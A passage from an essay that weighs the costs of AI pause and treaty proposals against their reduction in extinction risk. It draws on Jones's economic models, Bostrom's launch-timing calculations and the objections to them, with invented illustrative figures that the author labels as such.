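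The danger may also come from the act of building something new rather than from the years spent living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed then has an ambiguous effect on risk. If each dangerous invention carries a fixed risk, inventing it sooner makes no difference, but never inventing it avoids the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is of this type, since they expect building a superintelligence to kill people. If alignment research makes the attempt safer over time, waiting reduces the risk.

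The economists' argument applies better to the other dangers that people face while they wait, such as nuclear war or a pandemic created with existing AI. A safe superintelligence might remove many of these dangers, and a delay would postpone that help. If these dangers carried a combined extinction risk of 0.2% a year (another invented figure), they would raise the risk under a five-year treaty that held from 5% to about 6%.

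## Counting what the controls would cost

Even a policy that makes extinction less likely has drawbacks, and its supporters acknowledge some of them. Scher and colleagues write that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's lead, risking leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, and costing industry and investors money. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht notes that people who expect catastrophe often find a pause's economic and strategic drawbacks acceptable. They may be right, but they still need to know how large those drawbacks are, because a treaty lasting decades would do far more damage than a two-week wait.

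| Cost | Who bears it | Policies that incur most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Later cures | People who are old or ill during the delay | Long halts |
| Slower growth | Nearly everyone, with AI investors losing first | Long halts |
| Concentrated power | Small companies, customers, citizens | Licensing, deals between leading companies |
| Lost liberty | AI researchers, owners of large chip clusters | MIRI's treaty and, to a lesser extent, Plan A |
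| War | People in defiant countries and anyone drawn in | Treaties that authorise force |
| A halt that never ends | Everyone who would have benefited later | Treaties with no end date |

### Cures that arrive later

In the summer of 2026 Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asking for an AI pause, partly because a Stanford team had used AI to help make new viruses. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) replied that the viruses were good news. They attack bacteria, and they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. Doctors might one day use them against infections that drugs no longer cure.

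Sanders and Londoño could both be right, because getting better at designing viruses could help doctors and terrorists. A pause would delay both the benefit and the danger, so a critic who counts only the delay to medicine overstates the harm of pausing.

The lost medicine could still be the largest harm. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a quarter of those deaths as soon as it arrived, and that any delay to AI delays the cures equally. A five-year halt would then lead to 75 million more deaths. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period would lead to about 5 million, and even the two or three days that Lifland attributes to Anthropic's postponed training run would lead to around 100,000.

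The assumptions favor the critics, though. New drugs need years of trials, and if AI suggests treatments faster than hospitals can test them, a model that arrives four months late may delay cures by much less than four months. Patients would also keep the benefits of current AI. The Stanford viruses came from existing tools, so they show that AI already helps medicine but not how much a more capable model would add.

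Defenders of a halt also point out that it need not cover narrow systems. MIRI's treaty would let scientists keep building programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because AlphaFold relies on a technique that researchers first developed for machine translation. If governments had banned work on general methods ten years earlier, biologists might have waited longer for AlphaFold.

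Some of the people with the most to gain from faster medical progress would still rather wait. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist, wrote in a 2026 essay that she preferred a slower pace of AI development despite her own risk of cancer. Her preference can't settle the question for a patient who is already dying. But that patient can't accept a risk of extinction on everyone else's behalf, so governments have to consider both interests.

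### Growth and computer security

The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. Most other technologies came to depend on electricity, so a pause would have held back nearly all progress.

The comparison fits a long halt better than a short one, and it leaves out what people would keep. Hardly anyone had electricity in 1880, whereas under every policy on the list people could go on using present AI and finding new uses for it. A closer comparison would be a rule that let factories install any motor already on sale but forbade engineers to design a much more powerful one. Such a rule might cost little over a few years but a great deal over several decades.

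To illustrate with invented numbers, if the world economy would grow by 4% a year with better AI and 3% without it, a five-year halt would leave output nearly 5% lower than it would have been. Output would stay that far behind permanently if growth then returned to 4%, but if developers quickly made up the lost ground, the gap would close and the total cost would be far smaller.

Londoño describes a more immediate harm. He argues that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour, so the people who defend computer systems need the most capable models to stay ahead. If defenders stopped getting better models, attackers would eventually catch up.

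How serious this is depends on who has to stop. If only American companies paused, foreign attackers could soon have better models than American defenders. A worldwide halt would hold both sides at the same level, although attackers could still get better at using what they had. Amodei's waiting period would hinder defenders very little, since companies could use a new model for security work from the first day.

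### Power in fewer hands

Critics on the left and the right both fear that controls would help the biggest AI companies. *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, compares Sanders's pause to India's "License Raj", under which businesses once needed government permission to expand. Large firms hired lawyers and made friends in government, while the rules kept small ones from growing into serious employers or exporters.

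A pause might do the same, depending on where it sets the limit. If a law forbade anyone to go beyond today's best model, smaller companies could catch up with the leaders. MIRI's treaty sets the limit much lower, at 10²⁴ training operations, but lets companies keep using older models that exceeded it, so a newcomer might never be able to match them. The harm would be smaller than it sounds because some powerful models above the limit are already free to download, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

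The Daily Wire opposes some controls but would accept guardrails for the largest frontier models, autonomous systems with internet access and AI tools connected to biological laboratories. Large companies could learn to manage those rules too, so its objection is partly about how many businesses a law would cover.

Pacing may require competitors to agree on how fast to develop their products, which creates a different danger. Antitrust law exists partly to stop such agreements, since companies that promise not to outdo each other can charge more for worse products. Leading AI companies have asked for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes its own way to structure safety talks. A government could reduce the danger by setting the pace itself, as Amodei's proposed law would, or by supervising the talks and keeping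 prices and customers off the agenda.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that if AI is restricted to a few organisations, a single flaw could cause failures everywhere, even if every company behaves well. Everyone else would also lose the chance to build their own defences. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that spreading AI widely makes societies more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable system if superintelligence is possible. They doubt that a compromise between restricting AI and spreading it would work well.

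Power would not be spread evenly without the controls either. Training a leading model already costs more than nearly any company can afford, and Scher and colleagues fear that the race could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. A critic should therefore ask how much a policy would add to the concentration that is coming anyway. A waiting period may add nothing, while a treaty that freezes the present ranking for decades could add a lot.

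### What people would no longer be free to do

Some people would object to strict controls even if they worked. Reece (2026), a blogger, quoted the writer of the technology newsletter Stratechery, who found the idea of a national or global authority over intelligence so repellent that he would "rather roll the dice". The writer added, "Surviving isn't everything". Reece was unsure whether he agreed.

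MIRI's treaty would change little for most people, at least at first. Scher and colleagues describe its limits on research as "narrowly targeted" at work that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. Anyone could own chips with the combined power of up to 16 Nvidia H100s and train small models without asking permission. People with gaming computers and businesses that use chatbots could carry on as before.

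AI researchers would lose much more. They could not pursue, publish or teach some of the ideas they had spent their careers on, and inspectors might interview them about their work. Owners of large clusters would have inspectors in their buildings, although Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant controls inside the chips will later reduce the visits. Limits on AI research would reach further than the existing bans on publishing nuclear weapon designs, because the methods behind a dangerous AI overlap with those behind ordinary software. Few citizens feel less free because of the nuclear bans, but weapon designers are a small group with one purpose.

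The limits might also come to cover more. Scher and colleagues write that governments could change the thresholds after the treaty began, and that the research restrictions might eventually expand. Enforcement could require such changes, because if better methods leaked out despite the ban, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. Someone judging how much the treaty would restrict liberty should therefore consider what it might require in its twentieth year as well as in its first.

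Mowshowitz, who favours much stronger action than Amodei does, concedes part of the point in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He writes that keeping AI under control means giving some group of people a way to choose part of the world's path, and that there are reasons to worry about this. He proposes working on the best way to do it.

Scher and colleagues go further and argue that the present course threatens freedom more than their treaty would, because governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and repression. That comparison is fair for anyone who expects AI to become that powerful soon, but someone who expects slow progress would be accepting inspectors and banned research to prevent a tyranny they don't expect soon.

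### Enforcing a ban by force

If members of MIRI's treaty bombed a forbidden project, the country they attacked might fight back, and it might have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky accepted this risk in a 2023 TIME article, writing that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs.

Earlier attempts to stop weapons programmes by force have had different results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without setting off a wider war. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and the war and its aftermath killed hundreds of thousands of people. The invasion is an especially worrying precedent for a treaty that depends on intelligence agencies to find hidden computers.

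Suppose there is a 20% chance that a nuclear-armed country defies the treaty over the next few decades, a 25% chance that members then attack it, and a 10% chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. Multiplying the three gives a 0.5% chance of nuclear war. Even a chance this small matters, because such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people.

Defenders reply that countries would rarely have to carry out a credible threat, and that an unrestrained race could also lead to war. Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI might undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt a country to strike first. If the race carried a 2% chance of nuclear war (also an invented figure) and the treaty cut it to 0.5%, enforcement would count as a benefit. But if the race carried only a 0.1% chance, a treaty that carried 0.5% would raise the risk fivefold. This risk applies to treaties that authorise attacks,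 not to a domestic pacing law or a resilience programme.

### Whether a pause would ever end

Most of these harms grow with the length of a halt, so a permanent halt would be the most harmful. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would become permanent. It attributes progress in AI to the steady improvement of computer chips, known as Moore's law, and a huge increase in investment. It says investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and the mood of the markets. A pause would destroy the momentum and investors would be slow to return, leaving only the gradual improvement of chips. The essay reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's title to "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

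The claim about investors is plausible, because people who had just lost a fortune on half-finished data centres would want a good reason to build more. But AI research has had long slumps before, in the 1970s and again around 1990, and investors came back when the technology improved. Better chips would also make a new start cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $300 million in ten years, and companies could pay for that without an investment boom. Wolajacy's argument therefore supports a long interruption better than a permanent one. The exception would be a treaty that also held back chips, as MIRI's would, because then neither improved technology nor cheaper computing would bring investors back.

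Governments could also leave a ban in place. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points to the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit, and notes that nobody knows whether governments will ever lift them. It argues that there is a considerable chance a pause on AI would also become an indefinite ban in practice. But some pauses do end. Biologists stopped certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, met the following year to agree on precautions, and then resumed. That pause was meant to be temporary, and the work soon proved useful to medicine and industry. Even more people are waiting to profit from AI, so cloning is a poor guide to how long a pause on AI would last.

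Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the fear of a permanent halt feels "kind of crazy" to her, though she allows that she may be missing something. She compares it to someone on fire refusing to let her put it out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks that those who fear a permanent halt trust their own generation too much and later ones too little.

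Grace also argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" beside those of regulating it too little. She thinks badly designed rules will mostly slow AI by accident, which is much the same as overregulating it. This argument depends heavily on her first. If a halt is likely to end, overregulation delays progress by some years, which is obviously far less bad than extinction. But overregulation would be much closer to extinction in severity if a halt could last forever, because humanity might lose most of what it could have achieved. Grace also understates the harm some bad policies could do, since a badly run treaty could start a war or entrench a few companies.

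She has the better case against a truly permanent halt, which would require every later government to turn down an enormous benefit, including governments that had learned how to obtain it safely. But a temporary halt could also do great harm to people alive now, since a woman of 60 would gain nothing from a restart in 50 years.

Some supporters of a pause do want it to last that long or longer. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last decades, while people either prepare for superintelligence or "fortify" the pause so that it could continue indefinitely. Under MIRI's open-ended treaty, either the United States or China might be able to block an end to the restrictions, since the council needs both to agree. A fixed term or a clear test for lifting the pause would reduce this danger but might end the pause too early. Pacing hardly raises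 the problem, since companies keep building new models.

*AI pause the case for ASAP* considers a fear among supporters of a pause that if governments act now and no disaster seems close, the public will turn against AI safety, especially if the pause has damaged the economy. It answers that a first pause could make a second one easier, and that governments have to begin early because they can't stop AI at the exact moment it becomes dangerous. Either outcome is possible, but an expensive pause with no visible result would be more likely to cause a backlash than a cheap one, so supporters have a practical reason to keep costs down.

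### How people get the total wrong

Londoño writes that a pause would stop recent improvements in farming, public services and the number of young people starting businesses. Those improvements come from existing AI, which would stay in use during a pause on more capable models, so his list is closer to the cost of banning AI altogether. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, also for Cato, prefers solutions that don't involve "shutting down innovation". That phrase would suit a halt, but not a rule that made companies wait two months before using a new model in their research.

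People who fear extinction argue among themselves about the same mistake. Alexander's post attacks the idea that a careful company must stop on its own and raise awareness, with no plan for rivals that carry on. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company would lose much less under a better version. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, move staff to alignment and existing products instead of firing them, and resume training if no rival paused. It would lose some of its lead but keep its business and its researchers. Irving admits that companies may find even this difficult, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how others were responding.

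Double counting is easy to miss. If a pause lowered the value of AI companies by a trillion dollars (an invented figure), much of that fall would reflect profits that investors no longer expected from future products. A critic who adds the trillion to the value of the lost products counts part of the loss twice. An estimate can also count better medicine twice, as lives saved and as part of economic growth. And someone who argues that AI would leap ahead dangerously when a pause ended can't also count the full losses from a pause that never ends. A pause can't both end and last forever, so an estimate should weight each outcome by its probability.

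Ignoring what would happen without the controls can make their estimated net burden too high or too low. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. If it would keep doing so without a law, a 60-day requirement would add 46 days for Anthropic and the full 60 for a rival that doesn't wait. Critics who count 60 days for every company overstate the delay. They also tend to leave out harms that a slower pace might avoid, such as the economic disruption that Scher and colleagues expect from rapid automation. Supporters of controls make the opposite mistake when they credit a treaty with preventing misuse that better security would have prevented anyway.

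The last mistake is to treat every cost as zero because extinction is worse. Grace calls the cost of overregulation tiny by comparison, and in public argument "tiny" easily becomes "zero". Costs matter even to someone who would accept almost any loss to survive. Suppose two treaties would each reduce the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points, but one would also delay a malaria vaccine by ten years because its drafters failed to exempt medical research. Nobody should choose that one. Higher costs also give a treaty's members more to gain by cheating or leaving, so unnecessary costs can reduce the protection the treaty was meant to provide.

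## Weighing the risk against the cost

A policy's benefit is measured in percentage points of risk, while its drawbacks are money spent, delay and lost freedom. Even after estimating both, a government needs a common unit to compare them. American agencies already use dollars for smaller dangers, valuing each life a safety rule saves at about $10 million when they decide whether the rule is worthwhile. This value is based on what people will give up to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

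Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this price to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. American output is about $85,000 per person a year, so avoiding that risk for everyone is worth more than the country's entire annual output.

The same price gives a policy's break-even point, the risk reduction at which its benefit exactly equals its cost:

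break-even point = cost per person ÷ value of a life

Suppose a set of controls would cost $43,000 per person, about half a year's output. Dividing by $10 million gives 0.43%, so the controls are worth their cost if they lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.43 percentage points. Someone who shares the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% should support them if they would remove about a tenth of the risk. But the median superforecaster put the whole risk up to 2100 at 0.38%, and anyone who agrees should reject the controls even if they would remove all of it.

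The price works best for small changes in risk. At $100,000 a point, removing 20 points would be worth $2 million per person, or more than 23 years of output, and no country could pay that. The price also reflects American incomes. People in poorer countries cannot give up $43,000 each, so a worldwide treaty would need a different price in each country.

### How much a country should spend on safety

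Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares the risk from AI to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of a year's output, when people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so he argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier study, which assumed a death rate of 0.44%, he and two colleagues found that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

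He then models a country that faces a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
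|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

The best amount is lower when spending works badly, because the money achieves little, and also when it works very well, because less money is enough. Jones also gives a rough test of whether to spend anything at all:

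years available × share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × value of the lives at stake > 1

The value of the lives at stake, measured in years of GDP, is 0.6 in his main case, so the left side is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3, and spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the country should spend nothing.

Because nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs, Jones ran it 10 million times with different values, with the risk ranging from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In about a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or spending hardly reduced it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

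These results make a good case for spending much more on safety research, since even 1% of American GDP is almost $300 billion a year. But they depend on a guess about how much that money could reduce the risk, and the random runs only vary that guess over a range. Jones also assumes that companies will build AI whatever happens, so he does not compare safety spending with a pause. He points out that AI laboratories impose risks on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

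### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers whether to use a dangerous AI at all. He supposes that it would raise economic growth to 10% a year, from a normal rate of about 2%, but that each year of using it would carry a 1% chance of extinction. People should keep using it as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

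Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10, so they should start using the AI. As they get richer, they have more to lose by dying, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. If every doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side falls to 5 and they should never start. Jones says his two yearly risks are "completely made up", but they show how a small disagreement about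 the yearly risk can change whether people should use the AI at all.

In a second model, people face the whole risk at the moment they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk they should accept, first if the AI only makes them richer and then if it also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Value of each doubling of income | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
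|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the one before | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half the one before | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| A quarter of the one before | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, unlimited income hardly raises the acceptable risk, because money can do only a limited amount of good. A rich person gains little from another million dollars. Longer life raises the acceptable risk a great deal, because a lower chance of dying from disease can directly offset a higher chance of dying from AI.

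Jones finds the top row unappealing because it puts no ceiling on the value of income, so people would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited income. Economists usually assume that the value of extra income falls faster than the top row implies. If they are right, the prospect of wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent, and anyone who would accept much more has to justify it by AI's potential medical benefits.

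He leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he notes that many people would disagree.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Bostrom takes the argument from longer life much further. He adopts a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes only by how they affect people who exist now or will exist anyway. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because without far better medicine everyone now alive will die within a century or so.

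People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Average life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever the risk is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

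The 97% figure also comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, which are rarely the only choices. A patient facing dangerous surgery will often do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom therefore builds further models in which safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes at a rate of 2.5% a year (1 ÷ 40). The best moment to launch comes when another year of research would no longer save more lives than the delay costs:

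best wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[risk now × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)]

Here r is the rate at which the risk falls, m is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and n is the yearly death rate after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
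| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31 years follows from the formula. Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years there, an error that a reader noticed.)

A person who thinks the risk is 95%, as many at MIRI roughly do, should therefore want to wait years, even if she cares only about people alive today. But the best wait is mostly much shorter than the decades MIRI has in mind. Slow research can shorten it further, because waiting then brings little progress while people keep dying.

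Bostrom then adds complications to the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch at once. If they also value extra centuries less than the next few decades, they should wait about a year. The best wait keeps changing in this case because the advantages and disadvantages of waiting are nearly equal.

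In his most detailed models, research can speed up once developers have a finished system to study. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause at that point ranges from none to 1.3 years across his eight scenarios. It is often best to reach that point sooner than developers otherwise would. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards superintelligence and be ready to slow down just before they release it. He prefers a leading company using its lead to pause for safety over a government ban, because the company's pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

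### The objections to Bostrom and his replies

When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, many readers attacked its starting point. Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out things ordinary people want besides a long and pleasant life, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is worth studying separately and may be part of a more complicated truth about ethics, though he does not consider it the whole truth. He added that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents an earlier one.

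Another reader argued that any earlier generation following this reasoning would have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom answered that governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. That reply is convincing, since few voters would be indifferent to the end of humanity, even if everyone alive could first enjoy a full life.

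One reader recalculated the model's best wait for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and by the model's formula the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

Another objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the share of humanity that dies. In his simplest model, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Most people would find the first option monstrous. For anyone who cares about future generations, the second is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have children. Bostrom replied that the model shows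 only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that nobody should quote 97% as a risk worth taking.

Others asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom accepts that medical advances made without it would make it better to wait longer before building it, but he notes that progress against ageing has been slow and that people face other dangers in the meantime. He also assumes in his models that everyone would receive the new treatments. If only the rich did, most people would face the risk without living longer.

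### One point of risk against ten million years

In 2003 Bostrom made a calculation that instead favors delay. He started from an impersonal view, which values outcomes by all the good they contain, including the lives of people who might never exist. Galaxies last for billions of years, so humanity would lose a tiny fraction of what it could achieve if it delayed by a few decades, but all of it if it went extinct. If people could flourish for a billion years, a 1% chance of losing that future is as bad as losing 1% of it, or 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

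The two calculations differ in whose lives they count, so he has not contradicted himself. Even in 2003 he wrote that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, because people alive now might die before the benefits arrived.

Caring about the future can justify taking more risk. When Jones gives future people more weight, the acceptable risk in the case of unlimited income (middle row of his table) falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen life, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. In the second case, refusing AI would deny every later generation the longer lives. Jones considers only a choice between AI now and no AI ever, however. If people can wait and still get the longer lives later, the impersonal view favours waiting.

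However, nobody could safely wait 10 million years. If the other dangers that superintelligence might remove pose the 0.2% annual risk assumed earlier, a 15-year delay would add about 3 percentage points of risk, enough to cancel a 3-point reduction in the risk from AI. On the impersonal view, the main reason to hurry is that humanity could die out while waiting, and the lost time itself hardly matters.

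### The five-year treaty

We can now apply these methods to the earlier example of a five-year treaty, though they may not settle whether the treaty is justified. It lowered the risk of extinction from 20% to 17% if it had a 40% chance of holding, and to 15% if it had a 50% chance.

Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that superintelligence would give very long lives to everyone who survived its launch. For people alive now, almost all of the future good then depends on being alive at the launch and surviving it. The delay is worthwhile for them if

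share still alive after the delay × (1 − risk after the delay) > 1 − risk now

After five years, 0.9925⁵ of them, or 96.3%, would still be alive. The condition becomes 0.963 × (1 − risk) > 0.80, so the treaty must bring the risk below about 16.9%. At 17% the treaty just fails, because the chance of reaching the long life is 79.9% with it and 80% without it. At 15% the treaty passes, because the chance with it rises to 81.9%.

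For simplicity, the calculation assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive today, that no new treatments appear during the delay, and that the treaty has no other downsides. It ignores the value of the five years themselves, which is small beside many centuries, and gives no weight to children born later. It also counts five full years of delay even when the treaty breaks early, and this assumption changes the verdict on the treaty with a 40% chance of holding. If a broken treaty lasted only two years, fewer people would die waiting, and that treaty would pass, with a chance of 80.9%.

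The death rate matters even more. At Bostrom's 2.5% a year, the treaty would have to bring the risk below 10%, so both versions would fail. He chose that rate because it gives an average of 40 remaining years, but it exaggerates how many people will die soon, since much of the world is young and most young people will not die for decades. The actual rate of 0.75% is a better guide to a five-year delay. Using it in his formula lengthens the best wait for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the people alive today would die at a faster rate as they aged, but his preference for very short waits clearly depends heavily on the higher rate.

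| Method | Treaty that lowers the risk to 17% | Treaty that lowers the risk to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's price, if the treaty costs $43,000 per person | Passes: the benefit is worth $300,000 | Passes: the benefit is worth $500,000 |
| Chance of reaching a very long life, 0.75% dying each year | Fails narrowly | Passes |
| The same, with Bostrom's 2.5% dying each year | Fails | Fails |
| Bostrom's impersonal calculation of 2003 | Passes easily | Passes easily |

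The top row is more favourable than the middle two because the $10 million price covers only an ordinary remaining lifetime, and the invented $43,000 leaves out the centuries that people would lose by dying before superintelligence arrived. Two people who agree about every probability can therefore disagree about the treaty because one of them expects AI to cure ageing. Bostrom's argument for speed relies on that expectation, so a politician who doubts it should not use the argument.

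### Deciding when no probability seems trustworthy

All of these methods need an estimate of the risk reduction, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates are too unreliable to use. One response is to calculate the break-even point and ask whether the policy plausibly does better. Suppose a 60-day waiting period for new models would cost $500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the policy would break even by lowering the risk of extinction by only 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. A legislator can judge that the true reduction is probably larger without deciding whether the overall risk is 2% or 50%. This works well for cheap policies, but a treaty that costs tens of thousands of dollars per person still requires an actual estimate of the risk reduction.

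Another response appeals to the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The same principle is a good answer to anyone who wants proof that AI is dangerous before doing anything. But it leaves open how much to do, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective still requires comparing its costs and benefits.

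A stricter form of precaution is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. This rule would favour a halt if halting ruled out extinction, but a halt could still end in extinction, for example if a treaty collapsed and a careless secret project built advanced AI first. If the worst outcome of every policy is extinction, the rule gives no reason to prefer one over another.

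A person can instead compare how much she would regret each mistake. If superintelligence would have been safe, a five-year halt would cause at most about 300 million avoidable deaths, which is everyone who would die in that time. If it would have been deadly and a halt would have made it safe, going ahead would kill more than 8 billion people. The second mistake is about 27 times as bad, which favours the halt without any estimate of the risk. But the comparison depends on the halt working and ending on time. It also leaves out how likely each mistake is, so it would favour stopping any technology that somebody could imagine killing everyone.

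Some people prefer to argue about the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, whereas a furniture maker can generally sell a chair until somebody shows that it is dangerous. A superintelligence could do irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk, so it is reasonable to treat it more like the medicine.

A law that requires only "proof of safety" leaves someone to decide how much proof is enough. Suppose a developer has lowered the risk to 1% and could lower it to 0.1% with more work. At a death rate of 0.75% a year, that improvement is worth a delay of only about 14 months to people alive now who hope for very long lives. On the impersonal view, it is worth a delay of millions of years.

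Keeping options open is often better than choosing a launch date in advance. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, and people who wait can still launch a superintelligence later. Suppose a superintelligence's risk of killing everyone is equally likely to be 2% or 38%, and a year of testing would reveal which. Ten years of work would reduce the higher risk to 5%. A person alive today has an 80% chance of reaching a long life if developers launch at once, and just under 90% if they wait ten years whatever the tests show. If they test for a year and wait the full ten years only when the risk is high, her chance is about 93%.

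Bostrom finds a similar benefit from much less informative tests. In one of his scenarios, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the pause by two years, because good results let developers go ahead sooner. The benefit disappears if developers launch whatever the results, so the power to stop them has to exist before the tests do. Even people who don't yet want a halt therefore have a reason to set up inspections and chip registers early. But a halt can close off options if it becomes permanent or starts a war, so this reasoning supports measures that governments can renew or lift as they learn more.

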